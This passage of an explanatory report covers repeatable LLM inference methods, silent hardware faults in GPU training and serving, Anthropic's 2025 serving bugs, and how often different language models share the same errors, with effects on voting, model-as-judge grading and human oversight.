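The simplest remedy is to calculate with more digits, but according to Yuan and colleagues, 32-bit arithmetic takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. They developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference.

However, extra precision only makes changes rarer and never eliminates them. Very small gaps between the top two logits are spread fairly evenly, so a shift ten times smaller changes about a tenth as many tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that LayerCast reduced the typical shift between chips from 0.063 to between 0.00002 and 0.00004. LayerCast still gave different text on different chips for up to 0.51% of problems, compared with 31% to 100% for ordinary 16-bit inference.

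Batch-invariant kernels give a stronger guarantee, because the result is exactly the same at any load. But this holds only on the same type of chip and the same version of the software. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds for a set of requests that normally took 26, and a better kernel reduced that to 42. Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer batch-invariant modes. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, its mode is a beta feature that users have to switch on, and it may reduce performance.

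Guaranteeing repeatable replies can also slow down requests that don't need them. In Gond and colleagues' test, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the fast kernels and then rechecks it a few dozen tokens at a time in batches of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the program goes back and continues from the last token that did. Only requests that need a repeatable reply go through the check, and more than half of those never have to go back.

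Xin and colleagues point out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change because the software picks a different kernel when the load changes. Their method, Detent, fixes the few values that determine this choice and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal mode, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the modes built into vLLM and SGLang. Some of the slowest results came from servers with a growing queue. Detent depends on a good forecast of the traffic, since settings tuned for one kind of workload took up to 4.17 times as long on another.

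None of these methods guarantees the same result on an A100 and an H100. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse, from September 2026, guarantees it for a network's linear layers, which do most of the calculation. It uses ordinary arithmetic units instead of the matrix units, because the ordinary units follow the IEEE standard and so give the same result on every chip. It also fixes the kernel settings in advance, splits each sum based only on the size of the calculation, and always adds the partial sums in the same order. In every test, the linear layers' results were identical on the A100, L40S and H100.

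| Remedy | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | Text rarely changes | About twice the memory and time of bfloat16 |
| LayerCast | Text rarely changes | 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic |
| Modes built into vLLM and SGLang | Identical text at any load on one setup | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token |
| Detent | Identical text at any load on one setup | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, after tuning |
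| ReproFuse | Identical results in the linear layers on three types of chip | 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, but can't use the matrix units |

Giving up the matrix units sacrifices speed. Badash and colleagues report that on the A100 and H100 these units are at least ten times as fast as the ordinary units for some calculations. ReproFuse also does not change other parts of the network, including attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. Even so, the text was the same on all three chips in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the text differed for one problem out of 1,319 because the H100's attention kernel produced a slightly different number at a token where the top two logits were almost exactly tied. The final answer to that problem was the same on all three chips.

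Cooper and colleagues also warn against attributing differences to hardware too quickly. The changing date in Llama 3.2's template had caused what looked like a difference between chips. It affected ReproFuse as much as ordinary inference, and no arithmetic method could have prevented that.

Someone checking another company's results may not be able to change how that company runs its models. Badash and colleagues built software that imitates NVIDIA's matrix units on an ordinary processor, and it reproduced 100,000 random small multiplications exactly. The software is slow, and the team hasn't yet applied it to a complete model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues argue in *DiFR* (2025) that exact replay is rarely practical when companies use a mixture of chips and software. Their method reruns the model with the same random seed and accepts small differences. More than 98% of tokens still match,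 and larger deviations stand out. For example, the method could reliably detect from 300 tokens that a provider was using a 4-bit version of the model.

### A repeatable answer can still be wrong

Exact repetition makes results easier to check and faults easier to find, but it doesn't make answers more accurate. In Xin and colleagues' tests, SGLang's batch-invariant mode gave exactly the same text for each GSM8K problem at all three levels of load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B it scored 93.63%, about the same as the normal mode, so it got the same 84 problems wrong every time. Mistakes in the test itself may account for some of these. On a corrected set of 1,209 problems from the test, accuracy was between 96% and 97%, which leaves roughly 40 errors.

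A fixed order of addition settles each near-tie the same way every time, but not necessarily correctly. In the three-digit example, a computer that always adds the small numbers to 1.00 one at a time will always choose B, even though A has the higher exact score.

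## What happens when the chip or the compiler is faulty?

Two healthy chips can give different results because they follow different rounding rules. A defective chip departs from its rules, and its errors can be any size. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty GPU at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The researchers ran the same matrix multiplication on it about 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Engineers use the term "silent data corruption" for wrong calculations that trigger no warning.

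The size of the error depends on which binary digit is wrong. A computer stores a number as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits. In bfloat16, flipping the last digit of the fraction changes 0.5 to about 0.504, while flipping the first digit of the exponent changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10^38.

Small hardware errors are hard to tell from rounding. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another study from ByteDance, examined a defective GPU whose errors were smaller than 0.001. The reliable test is to repeat the calculation on a healthy chip of the same type, with the same inputs and the same order of addition. Two healthy chips will then give identical results, so any difference reveals a fault.

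### How a defective chip passes its tests

Factory testing misses some defects, others appear when a weak part first comes under stress, and others develop as the chip wears out. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a damaged connection can delay a signal slightly. If the signal arrives too late, the chip records the wrong value. This may happen only at certain voltages or clock speeds, so a test under other conditions won't reveal it.

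Many faults also depend on the numbers in the calculation. Testing a single multiplying circuit on all of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 pairs of 32-bit numbers would take seven months at a trillion pairs per second, and the result would hold for only one voltage and temperature. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. Three failed in 32-bit arithmetic and three in 64-bit, but all four were correct in both 16-bit formats, so a 16-bit test would have missed the faults.

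Memory protection doesn't catch these errors. Servers commonly use error-correcting codes, which store a few extra digits calculated from each piece of data. When the memory system reads the data back, it checks that the extra digits still match. Standard codes can correct one flipped digit and detect two. But if the chip miscalculates a number before storing it, the extra digits will match the wrong number. The codes can also miss three or more flipped digits and errors on unprotected connections, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026). On Zheng and colleagues' defective GPUs, the memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds showed nothing unusual.

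### What ByteDance found

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Ten had failed tests that used real workloads, and 13 had disrupted training. The team also compared ways of finding defective GPUs:

| Method | Share of confirmed defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Standard hardware diagnostics | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose faults | 37.5% |
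| Watching for unusual loss or gradients during training | 25% |
| SDCHunter, the team's replay system | 100% |

The standard tests therefore missed more than 60% of the devices. SDCHunter detected all of the devices, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy because it had also identified the defective GPUs in production. It found 91% of the artificial faults that the researchers inserted.

Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before the GPUs entered service. Another quarter appeared within the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Error rates usually rose once a fault appeared. The chip vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. These percentages come from a small number of chips at one company, but they are good evidence that testing a GPU only when it is new isn't enough.

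When the team replayed the workload that had triggered the alarm, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays. The team estimated that using an earlier replay method to find a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs would take almost three times as much computing as training the whole model.

Lei and colleagues measured how often faults occur. Their system checks some calculations while training continues, and in 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, this rate would mean one incident about every eight days. Google's estimate for training its Gemini models was similar, at one every week or two.

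The vendor's diagnostics caught only two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues tested. The rate is low partly because all eight had passed strict tests before entering service, which would have removed machines with more easily detected faults.

### Why exact replay needs deterministic computation

A faulty GPU can easily look like a software bug. In one incident, ByteDance's engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped in six of the runs, and not always at the same step. A bug in the code would usually cause the jump at the same step each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

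Large training jobs run many copies of the model on separate groups of GPUs. SDCHunter gives two of these groups the same data and compares short fingerprints of their intermediate results. If the fingerprints differ, it uses a third group to find which of the two is wrong. It then replays the step on the suspect group and a healthy one, finds the first table of numbers that differs, and traces it to a particular GPU.

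This works only if healthy GPUs give identical results. By default they may not, because a change in the network connecting them can alter the order in which they add numbers. When the team reran a job on 64 GPUs instead of 128, the loss changed more than it did when one GPU was faulty. ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds, the kernels and the order of communication in all its production training, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, however, repeatable settings slowed the training of some neural networks considerably.

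Detailed monitoring can also hide a chip's fault. When Zheng and colleagues added it, the error rates of two defective GPUs fell, probably because the monitoring changed the timing of the calculations.

### What corruption does to training

A fault during training can change a network's weights. Every copy of the trained network then has the altered weights, so an error that began on one device can occur wherever the network runs, even on chips that work correctly.

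In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They ran the same training on healthy servers, with a compiler that fixed the order of every calculation. In the worst case, the faults changed the gradient, which the training program uses to adjust the weights, by 5.1% of its size. The loss stayed almost identical to that on the healthy servers, but the weights drifted away from the healthy servers' weights. They drifted at similar speeds on most of the faulty servers, although some of these servers made errors far more often than others. The faults probably started the divergence and training probably amplified it, as it did when Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount.

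Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model on each server and tested it on CosmosQA, a reading test. The model from a healthy server got 90.8% right. Most of the models from faulty servers scored within a point of this, and their answers differed from the healthy server's model no more often than those of a model trained with another random seed. But on one faulty server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got 0%. On some others the loss jumped earlier, and the models recovered before training ended.

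*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025), a follow-up study of 12 faulty servers, found that the harm depended on the training settings and the size of the model. With stable settings, the final loss rose by at most 0.17%. When the learning rate was ten times as high, which made training less stable, five servers produced clearly worse results, and training on one of them broke down completely. Another test found a server that showed no faults with the team's standard model but eventually produced NaN ("not a number") values with a much wider one, so a test that trains a small model can miss a fault that a larger model would trigger.

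### Which faults fade and which persist

Researchers can't choose where a real defect occurs, so many studies insert artificial errors instead. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in two small language models. At 1% of training steps, they flipped four random digits in each of 100,000 numbers in one part of the network.

The lasting damage depended on which part of the model the errors affected. In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other token's value it takes in. Errors in the values, or in the layers that process each token separately, raised the loss sharply, but the effect faded during later training. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first, yet left the largest difference at the end. Attention converts the matches into shares that add up to 1,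 so even a huge error in a query or key can't produce a huge output. But such an error can still make the model take in information from the wrong tokens, and the weights then adjust to that.

The step that calculates gradients was vulnerable almost everywhere. Gradients are usually tiny, so many digits of their exponents are 0, and flipping a 0 to a 1 makes the gradient larger. To reduce the damage, the researchers multiply the loss by 2^15 before calculating the gradients, then divide the gradients by 2^15. This leaves the update to the weights unchanged but makes a flipped digit more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it.

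Altenbernd and colleagues reached a different conclusion about queries and keys. In their tests, errors raised the final loss almost only when they occurred in the gradient calculation. The two results may be compatible, because query and key errors could have lasting effects that were too small for Altenbernd and colleagues to detect. They compared changes in the loss with a variation of about 0.006 between random seeds, while repeated fault-free runs in Xia and colleagues' tests differed by less than 0.0005.

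Artificial errors also differ from real defects in ways that affect the remedies. TrainSDC calculates the queries and keys twice and raises an alarm if the results differ. This assumes that a fault won't produce the same error both times, but all 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues detected came from permanent defects, which recurred on the same GPUs. Many real defects are erratic enough for the check to catch, but it may miss those that produce the same error every time.

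Real errors aren't scattered at random, either. On one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues found groups of four wrong numbers at regular intervals, which they traced to a single matrix unit. Tyagi and colleagues tried to reproduce such patterns by simulating defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100, then inserted the resulting errors into 7,664 training runs. The models withstood rare faults, but faults in some circuits and number formats made training collapse even at moderate rates.

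### Faults while a model is answering

A miscalculation during inference doesn't change the weights, but it can affect anyone whose request reaches the faulty chip. In a July 2025 account of its data centres, Meta reported about one silent fault per thousand devices. It warned that a fault during inference could affect thousands of users and let outputs bypass privacy or integrity rules, but it didn't report how often this happens.

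Meta uses three methods to find such faults. Fleetscanner tests servers during maintenance and covers all of them every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers them in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for software errors that keep occurring on the same processor core, without running any tests. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41%. But when Zheng and colleagues applied it to GPUs, it found only 17.5% of the defective ones. That isn't surprising, since the method relies on visible software errors and most of the incidents in Lei and colleagues' study caused none.

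The clearest evidence of how faults affect a model's answers comes from faults inserted on purpose. Huang, Di and Li inserted one fault at a time into three open-weight language models and tested them on 13 tasks, including mathematics and programming (*Not All Errors Are Equal*, 2026). In the 16-bit number format float16, the worst errors came mainly from flips in certain digits of the exponent. Faults did the most harm while the model was reading the prompt or choosing its first token, because every later token depends on those steps. The tests did not measure how often faults give users wrong answers in practice.

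### The Anthropic incidents of 2025

Software faults can have similar effects on healthy chips. Three of them overlapped at Anthropic in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Started | Main fix | Affected models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | August 25 | September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug on TPUs | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

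The first was a routing error. Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens, and the replies were worse. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad replies repeatedly.

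The wrong TPU setting caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters, as well as obvious syntax errors in code. It affected the two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic gave no percentage for this fault or for the compiler bug.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some of the later steps to 32 bits to save time, so steps could disagree about the highest probability. Suppose the highest probability is 0.5017 in one step but is rounded to 0.5000 in another. If the program keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5017, it discards the most probable token.

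Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch. Removing it exposed a second problem, a compiler bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of these, where they would hardly matter. The bug sometimes made it drop the most likely token instead, but only with certain batch sizes and model settings.

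Losing that token can make an unlikely answer quite probable. If a model gives "Paris" 95% and "Lyon" 2%, removing "Paris" raises "Lyon" to 40%, because the remaining probabilities must add up to 100%. Anthropic switched to an exact method and did more of the calculation in 32 bits.

The company's evaluations missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. The evaluations were also noisy. If a model gets about 80% of 1,000 questions right, chance typically shifts its score by about 13 questions, while a fault in 0.8% of requests can spoil only about eight. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms. The compiler bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve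 users.

### Faults that look like ordinary mistakes

Similar problems have occurred in other widely used software. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 reports of silent errors in the programs vLLM and SGLang. Among the 70 resolved cases, the most common symptom was lower accuracy in text that still looked normal. About 19% of the causes were purely numerical precision issues, and the rest were software mistakes.

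To separate the two, Gu and colleagues compare a suspect program with a trusted one that runs the same model:

error ratio = (suspect program's distance from the trusted 32-bit result) / (trusted program's 16-bit distance from its own 32-bit result).

A ratio near 1 means the suspect program's error is no larger than normal rounding. If the ratio rises at one component and stays high, the bug is probably in that component.

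In one case, vLLM computed part of attention incorrectly for Google's Gemma 3, and the model's accuracy on a common-sense test fell by nearly 30%. Developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places. The model gave a neat list of steps when asked for the total cost of a food order, but its answer was $100 instead of $29.

One stray Thai word in an English reply is enough to reveal a fault, and Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it deploys new software. That check wouldn't catch the $100 total, which looks like an ordinary human slip. The only clue is that the reply's own figures, $45 for food and $9 for delivery, add up to $59 with the $5 tip from the question, not $100.

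## Do different models make the same mistakes?

If a model wrongly gives $100 as the cost of a food order, a second model would probably reach a different total and expose the error. A vote among several models might also correct it. But both methods help only where the models make different mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false agreement" for two models accepting the same false claim. Comparing their answers then doesn't expose the error, because the models would also agree if the claim were true.

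An error that many models share isn't particular to one trained network, but it may still be typical of machines rather than people.

### The arithmetic of false agreement

Suppose two models judge a set of false claims. One wrongly accepts a share p1 of them and the other a share p2. If r is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

FA = p1p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)).

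The term p1p2 is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The table applies the formula to two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. The last column shows how many of the better model's errors the other model exposes by disagreeing.

| Correlation of errors | False agreement | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
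| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

The two models can't both accept more than 5% of the false claims, because the better one accepts only 5%. Within that limit, the share they both accept varies tenfold, although neither model's accuracy changes. So you can't tell from a second model's accuracy alone how useful it is as a check.

### How often wrong answers coincide

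*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The data were stored answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

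Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. According to the study's regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate.

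The regression doesn't show why more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that models may be converging, but also note that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and that accurate models may choose those more often. Suppose a question has three wrong options. Two models that pick among them at random will match a third of the time. If two better models can both rule out the same option and pick at random between the other two, they will match half the time. Part of the higher agreement could therefore come from knowledge that the better models share, without any common flaw.

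Shared errors distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges and marked other models' answers correct if they matched the judge's. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because wrong answers that the judge shared counted as correct. It also understated the accuracy of models that were more accurate than the judge.

Shared judgements also matter when many organisations use different models for the same decision. In a simulation with real résumés, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random selection would leave out only 0.3% (0.75^20). Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so errors may not explain the whole difference.

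### Does a model from another family help?

A common precaution is to check a model's answers with a model from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 15 open-weight models from five families, including Llama and Qwen. The models judged fixed claims from five datasets. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to answer "Yes" and trained probes to classify each claim as true or false from the numbers inside the model.

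With one type of probe, the correlation of errors averaged 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for two models of different families, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35, compared with 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

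The formula shows how this can happen. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, false agreement is 9.8%. Replacing one model with another that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces false agreement to 8.2%, but if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, false agreement rises to 9.5%. Two of the five families in the study contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, switching families still reduced false agreement by at most about one percentage point. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

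After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, using probes instead of the models' own answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors, so the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy.

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but contradictions can reveal some of it without that knowledge. Suppose two models separately judge the statements "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, because the statements can't both be true. The rate at which this happens is therefore a minimum for false agreement.

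If two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and both also accept the true one in six of those, the six contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6%. The other four errors can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth this way. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11%. The method also detects fewer errors as models become more consistent, since a consistent model can still be wrong. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that offered it, so the rates may differ for models that reason first.

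### Why votes fall short

If models' errors were independent, a vote among many fairly accurate models would almost always be right. Correlation reduces the number of votes that really count. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula from survey statistics gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

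Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kinds of question. That comparison favours people because a human majority defined the correct answers, so most people could never be wrong together.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares a majority vote with the best single model in this study and in Kohli's.

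| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two replies (RewardBench) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Voting helps somewhat, though Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't because the models fail together. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote was nearly 10 points better. Only four models beat it, so someone who doesn't know which model is best would gain from voting. Still, 15 independent models with that average accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote, so shared errors greatly reduced the vote's accuracy.

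At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but voting doesn't reveal which one. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this share is a ceiling on the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers. The usual statistic, the average correlation between pairs of models, doesn't determine the ceiling. For example, three models might each get half the questions wrong, with no correlation between any two models' errors. All three could fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

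Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2% predicted from the pairwise correlations. A wrong answer key or a grading program that misreads correct replies would also make every model appear to fail. Chen regraded the answers after discovering that an earlier program had mis-scored models that wrote long replies.

Averaging has the same limits as voting. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities and collected 2.5 million answers. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which pulled their answers towards about a million. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by only 1.7% in the median case. If the answers had been independent and had not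 leaned in one direction on each question, the error would have fallen by at least 74%. Letting copies of a model debate made their answers 93% less spread out but left their shared error almost unchanged.

Mixing different models helps somewhat. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than for teams made up of copies of one model, though no mixture significantly beat a team of copies of the best model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five models that structured their replies to unrelated prompts differently. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

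### Shared errors in forecasting

Different models seem to make strikingly similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research by Mannes and colleagues, not from people answering these questions.

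The way Spiro measures error also raises the correlation. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so both models' errors include the same outcome. For example, two forecasters could give random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points and no relation to each other or to the events. If half of the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike, and people's errors might also be highly correlated on the same questions.

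The direction of the errors is better evidence, because all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts can't remove an error they all make in the same direction.

A model that differs from the others can still improve a group of forecasters. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) examined how best to divide five forecasts among several models on questions from a 2025 tournament, and the best division used four models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate by itself, but it was the hardest to replace because it correlated weakly with the others.

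### Telling the causes apart

Models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text or because developers trained them in similar ways. Shared errors can also come from questions with tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys.

Faulty answer keys are the easiest cause to check. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their key and flagged possible errors in 5.5% of the questions. Removing those questions changed the average error that models shared on a question by only 5.3%, so faulty keys weren't the main cause there. But they do explain some individual failures. Among the ten hardest Colombian questions, one had the answer option "thirty percent (10%)". Two others were about a government resolution that the models had not been given. On another two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and all 15 models chose another option.

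Rotating the answer options in a multiple-choice test can show whether models prefer a letter rather than an answer. Ali (2026) did this with 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the letter rather than the question. Little of this pattern remained when one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, was left out.

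Some wrong options attract many models, so Tieman and Markou compared each pair of models with the other 36 in their study. If most models that miss a question choose option C, two models that both choose C are no more alike than expected. After this correction, models that structured their replies differently still shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22.

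When Chen asked difficult science questions without listing any answers, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them. Tempting wrong options can't explain those failures. Multiple-choice tests may even hide some shared failures, because when dozens of models answer, at least one is likely to pick the right option by chance.

Question difficulty is the hardest cause of shared mistakes to separate from the others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalysed data from the HELM and HuggingFace leaderboards and found that allowing for difficulty greatly reduced or reversed the excess agreement between models. But the paper estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. If nearly all models share a flaw, the questions that expose it will count as difficult, and the results will not show the flaw.

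Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each answer, which avoids this problem. On the main test, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent voters. Many of the shared errors were therefore on questions that weren't especially hard for people, as we would expect if some of these errors are typical of machines.

The effects of shared text and shared training methods are hard to separate because developers rarely vary one without the other. For image networks, shared training data seemed to matter more than shared design. For language models, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on the HuggingFace leaderboard, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. Yet models of average accuracy with neither in common agreed about 40% of the time,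 far above the 13% expected by chance. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something more widespread, such as common training text, common methods or the questions themselves.

### Shared traps and borderline questions

Separate training runs of the same network can disagree on many items, even though different companies' models make the same mistakes. Both can happen if some questions mislead nearly every model while others are borderline.

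Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Every model gets the same 800 right and the same 50 wrong, and has an independent 60% chance of being right on each of the other 150. Each model will then make about 110 errors. Two models will disagree on about 72 questions, yet the correlation between their errors will be 0.63. A majority vote among 15 models will reduce the errors to about 82 by correcting many of those on the 150 uncertain questions. Adding more models can't reduce the total below 50, because they all get the same 50 questions wrong.

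The Colombian results show a similar pattern. If the models' errors had been unrelated, all 15 models would have been right on about three of the 305 questions and all wrong on almost none. Instead, all were right on 95 and all were wrong on five. They were divided on the other 205, where the choice of model could change the answer. The same mixture of shared and separate errors would explain why strong models' errors in HumanVQA were scattered across the questions that people found easy, with few questions that most models missed.

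Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated that errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. This suggests that roughly 59% of the variation in error was common to the models, 32% was specific to one model, and 9% changed from one attempt to the next. Asking the same model again can reduce only the error that changes between attempts, while asking a different model that is about as accurate can also reduce the model-specific error. These estimates come from small models answering without extended reasoning, so the proportions may be different for today's strongest models.

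## What do these errors mean for people who deploy and check AI systems?

Instead of using a second model, an organisation can have a person check the first one's work, or limit the model to tasks it does well. Either way, somebody needs an idea of where the model is likely to fail, and people tend to base that idea on their experience of other people. This can mislead them, because a language model that solves a difficult equation might still add up a shopping bill wrongly, which a person who can solve the equation would rarely do.

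### Judging a machine by human standards

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. People solved 67% and ChatGPT solved 82%, and ChatGPT did no worse on the problems people found hard than on those they found easy. Other participants, who were paid for accuracy, then estimated the chance that ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would solve a particular problem. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell as problems got harder for people, about half as steeply as their estimates for a person. Accurate estimates for ChatGPT wouldn't have fallen at all. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than after a hard one.

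In another experiment, 117 participants chose whether a person or the AI should do each of 60 problems, and learned after each choice whether it had worked. Half of the problems came from an easy set, of which people solved 78%, and half from a hard set, of which people solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of both. Giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI is the best plan and gets 72% right overall, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its replies like a chatbot, 34% of participants still gave it both sets after all 60 choices, and 55% chose the best plan. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" without human features, 15% gave it both sets and 73% chose the best plan.

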